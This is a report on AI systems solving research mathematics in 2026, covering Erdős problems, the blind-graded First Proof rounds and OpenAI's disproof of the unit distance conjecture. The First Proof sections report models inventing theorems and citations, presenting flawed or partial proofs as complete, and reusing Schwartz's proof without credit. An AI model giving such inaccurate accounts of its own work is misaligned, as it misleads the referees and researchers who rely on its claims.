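Tao had started a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and by January he could see a pattern in it. He noted that solutions produced entirely by AI tended to be short and to use standard techniques. For moderately difficult and novel results, people usually worked with AI tools that supplied key steps or calculations. In the hardest cases, mathematicians did most of the work by traditional means and used AI for secondary tasks such as code, references and pictures. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* attributes part of this pattern to a selection effect,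 because autonomous systems can work through long lists of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions.

Some results are hard to classify. In January 2026 Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 281. Tao called the solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Feng and colleagues list it in one place as an autonomous solution and in another as redundant with earlier literature. Both descriptions are defensible, because the theorem was already known but the AI's proof, which Tao found "rather different" from earlier ones, may well have been new.

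In spring 2026, Price used GPT to solve Problem 1196, which was harder to dismiss as a forgotten exercise. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* quotes Tao as saying that people had looked at the problem but "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They had apparently started by translating the problem into probability theory, while GPT worked with the original formulation. Daniel Litt, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, told Nature that this one was "reasonably interesting".

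### How announcements changed

A month after Weil's post, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* put rediscoveries, literature searches, joint work with people and new results in separate chapters. DeepMind held back its Erdős results while it checked them, even as others published solutions to several of the same problems. On Tao's advice, it also prominently reported the number of failures. When OpenAI announced its much more important result on Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026, it published an assessment by nine outside mathematicians alongside the proof.

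Amateurs had fewer experts to call on. Price has said he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, and he depended on Barreto to find mathematicians to check them. This worked well for Problem 1196, and both men co-authored a paper with Tao and others. But Bloom says many people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked and that no person has read.

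More researchers now report how many problems they tried, but what counts as a success can still be disputed. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements came from only seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) tried their own agent on 30 open problems supplied by researchers. The researchers had reviewed 21 of its answers, of which five were complete solutions and two correctly solved an easier question than the one asked.

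At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao still complained that "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom cite this complaint as a reason for Epoch AI's test on 68 Erdős problems, announced in September 2026.

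## First Proof: tests set by mathematicians in 2026

Bloom's list was hard to use as a test because some of its "open" problems already had published solutions, and the rest had no known answer to compare with the AI's. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians instead used problems they had solved in their own research but had not yet published. Their project, First Proof, has held three rounds. In the first, people ran the AI systems themselves, and outsiders couldn't tell how much help the systems had received. For the next two, First Proof ran every system and recruited experts to mark the proofs without knowing which system had written them. The best system passed six of ten problems in June and nine of ten new ones in October.

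### Ten questions with encrypted answers

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posed ten questions from fields ranging from representation theory to numerical linear algebra. Each came from an author's own research, and that author already had a proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem, and many were too minor to publish alone. The authors put the answers online in encrypted form and promised to release them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. Until then, anyone could try the questions on any AI system. The name comes from baking, where the first proof is when the whole dough rises, before the baker shapes it. The authors meant this round to be preliminary and did not consider it a benchmark.

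First Proof's design avoided several of FrontierMath's problems. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had some of the answers, whereas First Proof had no funding. None of its authors worked for or advised an AI company, and they promised not to while they contributed. Models could search the web freely because the answers weren't online. Nearly all the questions required a proof, whereas FrontierMath's required a final answer. First Proof's authors pointed out that final answers are suited to automatic marking, and so to reinforcement learning.

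Choosing the questions carried some risk of a leak, because the authors tested about 20 candidates on public models from Google and OpenAI. They kept only those for which no model found an earlier answer. By their reading of the terms of service, Google would normally keep these chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. The companies therefore had the questions a little early, but not the authors' solutions.

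Question 6 gives a fair idea of the level. It concerns networks in which every point is given a number, and each link is given the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. A set of points is "ε-light" if, whatever the numbers, the squares on links within the set add up to at most ε times the total for the whole network. In a network of 100 points where every point links to every other, with ε = 0.1, the light sets are those with at most ten points. The problem is whether every network has a light set of comparable size, meaning at least *c* × ε × (number of points) members, where *c* is a positive constant that is the same for all networks and all ε between 0 and 1. A guess of "yes" or "no" has a fair chance of being right, so only the proof is worth marking.

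In their own tests, Abouzaid and colleagues gave each model one attempt, with no follow-up. According to The Sociable, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently offered proofs for all ten questions, and two were correct. The team expected that they could get better answers by going back and forth with the models, but chose not to, in order to follow a clear protocol.

### OpenAI's five proofs

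OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model still in training, and posted its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) rated the attempts at questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as having a high chance of being correct. The company had also believed its proof for question 2 was correct, but changed its mind after seeing the First Proof authors' commentary and other people's analysis. Outside experts had given feedback, but nobody had formally graded the work.

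OpenAI was open about the ways in which people had taken part:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After hearing from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some questions they picked the best of a few attempts themselves.

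Each kind of help could be trivial or decisive. On a five-page lemma, choosing the approach can be most of the work, so a person who tells the model which approach to return to may have supplied the key idea. Asking the model to clarify a step may only improve the wording, or it may alert the model to a gap. OpenAI described this help as "limited human supervision", which may well be accurate, but it's impossible to tell from that description which proof received which kind of help.

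The model was also still being trained during the test. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that it solved questions 9 and 10 over the first weekend and at least three more later, including question 6 and, two days after that, question 4. He enjoyed watching it get "tangibly smarter day by day". The five proofs therefore came from several versions of the model, and no single version scored five out of ten.

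A full record of the conversations would have settled much of this. Abouzaid and colleagues had asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible. OpenAI instead added an appendix of prompts and examples that "aim to simulate our manual interactions". The appendix shows the general style of the help but not what anyone typed about question 4.

*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a post on the Silicon Reckoner newsletter, went further and called the human input "strictly against the rules". The criticism has some merit, since the organisers wanted all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. But they could not enforce this and later acknowledged that they hadn't tried. OpenAI called the effort a "fast sprint", conceded that it fell short of a controlled evaluation and offered to discuss a more rigorous one. The objection is much stronger against anyone who cites the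 five proofs as autonomous work than against OpenAI's own account.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, the agent it had earlier run on 700 Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites DeepMind's paper, titled "Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously". Checking was hard even where nobody disputed the autonomy, as two of Aletheia's answers to question 7, on a class of symmetry groups, show. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one answer as valid and the other as invalid. The invalid answer contains two proofs. The first has a hidden fatal error, and the second relies on the first.

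The same study used these answers to test an AI proof checker built on GPT-5.4. Without help, the checker was likely to miss the real error and flag an assumption that specialists conventionally make about the groups. The researchers had to cut the text down to the first proof and state the assumption explicitly to test whether the checker could find the error at all.

Together, the AI systems solved at least six of the ten questions, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proofs Second Batch of Math Problems Test AI*. It adds that mathematicians found some of the other solutions nearly impossible to vet and had only an online message board for discussing them. The organisers concluded that next time they would have to run the systems and recruit the markers themselves.

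### How the June test worked

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more formal test. By then the organisers had set up a non-profit foundation. Seventeen mathematicians contributed ten new problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They agreed not to work for or advise AI companies from March to September 2026. Each problem also came with a statement, written before the test, describing what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find.

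In late April the contributors tried their candidate problems on versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, through a service that kept none of the data. First Proof dropped two candidates after the models connected them to published results. No model solved any of the ten problems in the final test. The set is therefore skewed towards problems that were too hard for slightly weaker models, and a score on it probably understates how often AI can prove an ordinary unpublished lemma.

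To enter, a team had to submit code that called only models that any member of the public could use on 28 May. The system had to take in all ten problems at once, work without further input and finish within 24 hours, but it could use any amount of computing. Teams also had to let First Proof publish the code, the output and the logs.

First Proof then ran each entry between 28 May and 1 June on a fresh rented computer that it controlled. The systems could use the internet to call models and fetch papers, but their developers could not intervene. Abouzaid and colleagues call autonomy under these conditions "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in February. OpenAI's entry was just ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a short prompt from Mehtaab Sawhney, who now worked at OpenAI and whose literature search had begun the Erdős episode the previous October.

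Thirty specialists, three for each problem, marked the solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. They saw animal names such as Ocelot and Badger in place of the systems' names. Two or three referees read each solution and gave it one of four ratings:

- *Essentially flawless*: any disagreement is about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors that a specialist could readily correct.
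- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but carrying it out needs significant further effort.
- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The editors then settled on a single verdict, and the top two ratings counted as a pass. A referee who was unsure whether a gap was minor or major had to decide whether they would trust a specialist's repair without reviewing it. The editors also ruled that a comprehensible and correct proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

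### Seven problems out of ten

The table counts the editors' verdicts for each system.

| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
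| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil passed six problems, the UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro five each, and Momus one. ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept failing. The organisers thought it might well have earned the top rating there, since it had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, therefore credited the best system with "six or seven". Timeouts also corrupted parts of Momus's run, and its cost is an estimate from list prices.

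Seven problems each had at least one passing attempt. On Problems 8 and 10 the best attempts needed major revisions, and every attempt at Problem 4 failed.

Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that academic teams can build harnesses that improve on the underlying model, at considerable expense. The evidence is ProofCouncil, a harness that solved Problems 3 and 5, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone had failed to solve. The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but cost 41 times as much.

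Judging by the contributors' statements, the time mathematicians spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI systems could solve it. Problem 6, about a kind of lattice built from a tree, came out of four to five months of serious work by two mathematicians. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Problem 4 probably took its author, Larry Guth of MIT, about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system solved it. The mismatch is partly because the months spent on Problem 6 included finding out what was true, whereas the AI systems received the finished statement and only had to prove it. First Proof's organisers themselves stress that they test only the last stage of research, after someone has found the right question and definitions.

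Problem 4 is to determine how a map from one four-dimensional box onto another constrains the boxes' side lengths if the map never enlarges any two-dimensional area. All four systems failed. ProofCouncil spent $951 on it, more than on any other problem, and reduced it to a complicated inequality that it did not prove. The UCLA system proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Momus stated two false inequalities on the first page of its answer. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that would immediately imply the result, but the Guth paper it cited contains no such theorem.

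The organisers wrote in their summary that no system made substantial progress on Problem 4. This is slightly harsh on ProofCouncil because, according to the verdict on its solution, it made non-trivial progress beyond the existing literature and had some of the ideas in Guth's proof, though not the most novel one. ProofCouncil also stated clearly that it had not proved the result.

Nature judged that the systems had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, and Howlett's headline gave them a C–. No person took the test, so neither verdict rests on a human score. A top specialist would very likely beat the AI systems on a problem in the specialist's own field, but it is hard to imagine one mathematician solving five problems in computability theory, discrete geometry, lattice theory, topology and algebraic combinatorics within a day. Nature noted that this was the first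 test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians, so there was no earlier result to compare the scores with.

### What the referees objected to

The referees repeatedly complained that the AI solutions covered routine steps in great detail and skipped the hard ones. On Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro explained the easy material clearly and at length but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to "standard arguments" and cited important but irrelevant works. On Problem 10, it cited a paper for the main technical result without indicating how to apply it. Its solution to Problem 5 relied on a published theorem that guarantees a property *almost* everywhere, but misquoted the theorem as guaranteeing the property everywhere. The editors thought a non-specialist would have trouble pinpointing that mistake.

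OpenAI's prompt may have encouraged such behaviour. It told the model to support every intermediate statement with a proof or a careful citation, and not to "return until a complete proof is achieved". A model that fails to find a proof cannot honestly obey that instruction. The systems did sometimes disclose gaps in their work. On Problem 5, the UCLA system acknowledged that it had not established the conditions it needed, and Momus described its solution as partial.

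Problem 3 shows how a false lemma can support an argument that otherwise looks complete. In this problem, some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability *p*. The task is to find every *p* for which, whatever the weights are, the included weights total at least *p* with probability at least *p*. With three equal weights and *p* = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the three are included. The probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so the condition fails for this *p*. The UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both produced purported proofs that the condition holds for every *p* up to 1/3. Both proofs relied on lemmas attributed to published work that did not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas.

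Nobody knows the complete answer to Problem 3. Its authors had a proof only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a link to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that link but proved the statement for the values 1/*k* and for most values of the form 2/*k*, where *k* is a whole number. The referees thought the second result was new and passed the answer with minor revisions. Their decision was reasonable, but passing a partial answer that differed from the authors' own took expert judgement.

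The most serious complaint was about credit. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band, the one-sided loop with a half twist. For First Proof he replaced the paper with triangles that may stretch and shrink, so that no one could simply quote his theorem. An AI system would have to either find a new proof or recognise his paper as relevant, understand it and adapt it to the new setting. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his.

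All three systems that passed under the grading rule translated Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil adapted parts of it line by line, reusing his terminology and the labels T, B, D and H, without citing him. The UCLA system used the same labels and cited two older works on the subject but not his. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited his paper, but only as background to another part of its argument. One referee, whose identity the editors admit readers can guess, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" among the citations. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a person who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism.

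Referees flagged missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. On Problem 1, the referees who read the UCLA and ChatGPT solutions noticed a strong resemblance to work by the logician Dan Turetsky, which neither solution mentioned. One referee wrote that if the systems had drawn on his papers, the omission was "a serious and very concerning oversight". The referee could not tell whether they had, and as with Aletheia's Erdős solutions, even a complete log might not have been enough to find out.

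Some of the work was new, however. For Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil used a different method from the three authors, who had needed four to five weeks. It also proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than theirs, and all three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2, which had copied from Schwartz, also contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees. A pass in the June results can therefore mean a new method or an uncredited translation of somebody else's, and readers need the reports to tell which.

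### Internal models and company money

OpenAI was the only company with its own entry in June. Neither Google DeepMind, whose Aletheia had taken part in February, nor Anthropic had a system in the test, although ProofCouncil used models from both. The eligibility rules would have excluded any agent whose code its owner wanted to keep private. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers also turned down offers to test the most advanced internal models.

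They declined because they wanted to report on AI that mathematicians could in principle use, and to publish everything about how each answer was produced. As a result, First Proof's scores can lag behind the abilities of the companies' internal models. In February, public models had answered two questions in the authors' tests, while OpenAI's internal model had probably answered five. Those figures are not a clean measure of the lag, because the public models had one attempt and OpenAI's had retries and advice. But companies tend to make their largest mathematical claims about internal models, and a test that excludes those models can neither confirm nor refute the claims. If First Proof had accepted the offers, it would have learned more about the most advanced models, but no one else could have repeated the test.

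First Proof later sought donations with no conditions attached from the companies whose systems it was considering. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had donated, and a grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, was pending. Other money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund. First Proof promised to spend the company donations on creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for the referees, and not on paying its editors or directors.

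This tie is much weaker than the one between OpenAI and Epoch AI. The donors own none of the problems, and they received the solutions and the referees' reports on the same day as everyone else. The referees benefited from the donations but did not know whose work they were marking. The editors did know, and they made the final decisions, but the company money could not go to them. First Proof still faces some pressure because it relies on gifts from the companies it tests, and a company that disliked its results could stop giving. Nothing in the June verdicts suggests that this made the editors lenient, and they published a full account of how OpenAI's model had invented a theorem.

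### Nine out of ten in October

The third round used another ten problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof ran the systems between 2 and 5 October, and 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University a few days later. This time they gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. The correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. A system that submitted nothing received zero, so for the first time a system was better off submitting nothing than submitting a wrong proof.

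First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the remaining scores.

| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with four others | 9 |
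| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem had at least one correct solution. The one problem that ProofCouncil missed, "geodesic boundaries", was among the seven that GPT-6 Astra solved by itself.

First Proof describes this as two more correct answers than in June for both ProofCouncil and the underlying OpenAI model. For ProofCouncil, that is true only if it is credited with Problem 6, which it never answered. By the published verdicts, it rose by three, from six to nine. The OpenAI model's rise from five to seven is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If a model had the same 60% chance of solving every problem in both rounds, its two scores would differ by two or more about half the time. The fall in price is much clearer. OpenAI's run cost $36, down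 from $117 in June, even though the problems allowed longer proofs, and ProofCouncil's cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888.

The results also give only mixed support for harnesses. MerLean, which could use GPT-6 Astra, solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than the bare model but cost about 52 times as much. First Proof raises the concern that mathematicians without large computing budgets may be shut out of some basic research.

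Anthropic's Siege made the most visible use of the option not to answer, declining five problems and getting three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right, so Siege's answers were no more reliable despite the problems it declined, at least on these small numbers. The results are not a clean comparison of the two companies, because GPT-6 Astra ran at maximum effort with web search, while Siege ran at a lower effort setting and without web search. ProofCouncil also had access to Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model that Siege did not use.

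Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Every solution it submitted contained major errors, and the run cost about $2,000. The reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put it at least ten months behind the leading models. In May, Epoch AI had measured a lag of about four months for open-weight models across general benchmarks. This was the round's most discouraging result for mathematicians who want AI that no company can withdraw or change.

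The referees' earlier complaints still applied, though less strongly. Frontier models cited the literature much better than in June, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven for ProofCouncil. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, so some proofs judged correct were still unpleasant to read. The funders now included Google.org and DARPA, the US military's research agency. First Proof said that it used the donations from Anthropic and OpenAI only for scientific and outreach work.

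Jiang and colleagues, who include several members of UCLA's June team, ran a new harness called Ansatz on the June problems without web access. They reported complete solutions to nine of the ten, including Problem 4, and a partial solution to Problem 3. A language model checked these solutions, but no referee graded them. The human solutions had also been public since 10 June, so a newer model might have been trained on them.

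Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues is a reason for caution about such checks. In a version of the harness where the AI workers reviewed their own claims, they rejected 3 of 831. A separate model re-examined 206 of the accepted claims, not chosen at random, and rejected 20, which ruled out one of that version's seven apparent solutions. The main Ansatz run had a separate checker throughout, so its results deserve more trust. The run's proof for Problem 4 used 281 million tokens.

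First Proof plans its next round for the first half of January 2027 and will test open-weight and closed systems separately, to find out how the open ones fail.

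## The unit distance result and the Leiden Declaration, May and June 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. The conjecture was much better known than any problem on Bloom's list that AI had solved over the winter. Outside mathematicians had checked the argument, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a simplified proof and nine opinions of it. Thirteen days later, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration, which objects to how companies handle credit, access and publicity in mathematics. The unit distance result is a useful test of those objections because the proof was correct, so any complaint about it has to concern something other than correctness.

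### The problem

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly 1 apart among *n* points on a flat sheet. Nine points spaced 1 apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. A large square grid gives about 2*n*. Spacing the grid points 1/5 apart gives more, because some diagonal pairs also count. A point three steps across and four steps up from another is exactly 1 away, since 3² + 4² = 5². A point well inside the grid then has 12 partners instead of four. On a 16-by-16 grid, this spacing gives 976 pairs, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, while a spacing of 1 gives 480.

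Larger grids allow spacings with more of these diagonals. Erdős showed that a good choice gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. Because log log *n* grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. By 1995 he was offering $500 for a proof or a disproof. Nobody came close to proving the conjecture, and the best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times *n*^(4/3).

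OpenAI's model proved that there is a fixed δ above zero such that, for infinitely many *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance. It gave no value for δ. Will Sawin of Princeton then obtained an exponent of 1.014114, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). With this exponent, the guaranteed number of unit distances per point grows very slowly, doubling only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹. Any fixed δ above zero is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture, but the exponent for the true maximum could still be anywhere between Sawin's and 4/3.

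### How the construction works

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. After scaling, two points are 1 apart when their difference has absolute value 1, as (3 + 4*i*)/5 does. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. A number in one of these systems has *f* different positions in the plane, so the whole system forms a grid in a space of *f* complex dimensions. The model chose systems in which a number with absolute value 1 in one position has absolute value 1 in all of them. The proof then goes as follows:

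1. Take all the grid points inside a box in the *f*-dimensional space.
2. Add a number of absolute value 1 to a point near the middle of the box. The result is another point in the box.
3. Keep only one of each point's *f* positions, which flattens the grid into the plane. No two points land on the same spot, and the two points from step 2 land exactly 1 apart.
4. Repeat with larger and larger *f*.

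The last step works because the number of points and the number of partners per point both grow exponentially with *f*. Suppose the box holds 100^*f* points and each has 2^*f* partners. Then *n* is 100^*f*, and each point has about *n*^0.15 partners however large *f* becomes. Erdős thought a fixed power of *n* was impossible. The real power is much smaller than in this example, and the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ for the total number of pairs.

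The hard part is finding number systems that contain enough numbers of absolute value 1 and whose grids do not thin out as *f* grows. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides an infinite tower of ever larger systems whose grids stay dense enough. In the simplified proof, the ordinary prime 101 splits into more and more factors as the systems get larger. These factors can be combined in so many ways that many combinations must fall into the same class, and each combination after the first in a class yields a new number of absolute value 1.

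Most of these ingredients already existed. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar sorting argument, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split. Coding theorists had also used such towers. The new idea was to let the number system grow without limit in a problem about the plane. The model's proof was more roundabout than necessary because it made many primes split at once. After reading it, Sawin noticed that one was enough.

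He also explained why specialists might have missed the construction. The natural generalisation is to pick one larger number system and let the grid grow, as Erdős had done. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help.

### What the nine mathematicians made of it

Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the subject's top journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Daniel Litt considered it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that was exciting in itself. They disagreed more about how hard the result had been to find.

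Gowers had at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon "be all over for mathematicians", and was relieved to learn that the model had instead found a counterexample. A proof would have seemed to him to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things. He suggested measuring difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct the argument. For the disproof, one hint would be to look for a counterexample, and another to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers guessed that the full list was fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture of Erdős. He called this wild speculation, and admitted that he did not know enough number theory to assess the disproof in detail.

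Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the AI's. But she added that, without the AI's proof, nobody had a reason to assemble them. Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests she may have underestimated the difficulty. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size and got nowhere. He had also thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails after a great deal of work. The model persisted longer with unpromising work. Most of its published reasoning is about looking for a counterexample to a conjecture that nearly everyone believed.

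Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the disproof had taught mathematicians anything about the problem. In his view, it showed that deep number theory has more to offer geometry than they had suspected. OpenAI quoted this passage in its announcement but stopped just before Bloom's remark that some people in the field might be disappointed because the argument offers no powerful new geometric tools. The company's own researchers did not claim otherwise. Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American, "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming."

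### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI described the system as a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem or given it a harness for searching through proof strategies. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. According to a footnote by Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the writing.

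OpenAI published the edited proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning, but not the original output. The outside experts had not seen that output either, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. They could vouch for the proof, but had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the model had produced it autonomously. The wording of the prompt also matters, because telling the model to "look for a counterexample" would have given it the first hint on Gowers's list. Scientific American reports that the staff asked the model whether Erdős was right, which would not have hinted at the answer.

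OpenAI was fairly open about repeated attempts. After the first success, it measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computing. Understanding AI reads OpenAI's chart as showing success about half the time at the largest computing budget. That is a good answer to the suspicion that the company made thousands of attempts and published the only one that worked, but it does not explain why OpenAI announced this problem rather than another. OpenAI had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but the announcement does not say how many problems were in the collection or how many the model failed to solve. Wood also raised this point, warning that readers who see only the success can easily draw the wrong conclusions about AI's abilities.

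The announcement also gives no cost. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimated it from the roughly 120 pages of summarised reasoning. He assumed the full text was 20 times as long, or at most about two million tokens. Generating that many tokens would cost no more than $100 at the highest raw running cost he knew of, or $540 at the price OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5 Pro. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate covers only one successful run.

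Outsiders could not use the model, but Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, soon found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. Two groups translated the argument into Lean. One version, described in *Beyond the Library* (2026), runs to 14,831 lines, and the other to about 33,000. Both assume the same two earlier theorems about number systems. The first group checked its statements of these theorems against the published sources, so there is very little doubt that the disproof is correct.

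### The Leiden Declaration

The declaration grew out of a September 2025 workshop on mechanisation and mathematical research at Leiden University's Lorentz Center, and was not a response to OpenAI's announcement. About 60 people from ten countries attended the workshop. Sixteen of them, from 15 universities, spent the next eight months writing the declaration, with Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology as convener. The group included mathematicians, computer scientists and historians. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden, told Scientific American that he had never been through so much debate over a text of that length.

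The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the worldwide body for mathematics, endorsed the declaration. So did the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) summarises the text without endorsing it. Ganapathy, one of the declaration's 16 authors, wrote in an email titled *Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics* that about 1,500 people had signed by early June. The declaration's website has since listed 4,445 signatories.

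The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) lists five values of mathematical research and a threat to each.

| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and explain why a result is true | AI produces convincing but faulty arguments, which put reviewers under pressure; formal proofs can misstate the theorem |
| Named authors take credit for results and responsibility for errors | Models reuse published work without citing it, and companies train them on work whose authors did not foresee this |
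| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Institutions may reward AI use for its own sake, to the disadvantage of people who lack access or refuse to use it |
| Mathematicians judge work by its depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, and play down earlier human work |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions and build up shared expertise | Companies may favour questions that suit AI, and underfunded universities work with them on unequal terms |

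As an example of the fourth threat, Portegies pointed out that Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's olympiad results in 2024, more than a year before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods.

The working group makes 11 recommendations to individual mathematicians. It says they should report the software and computing they used, actively look for earlier work that an AI may have drawn on, take full responsibility for proofs and citations, and give credit only to people. It also asks them to consider whether getting a result sooner is worth compromising these values.

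The Leiden Declaration asks professional societies and funders to require human explanations of important AI arguments, along with formal proofs or outside review where appropriate. It also asks them to insist on peer-reviewed publication, oppose the use of papers as training data without consent, and support laboratories that are independent of industry. It asks governments to regulate AI companies, pay for public computing, and consult experts before believing press releases.

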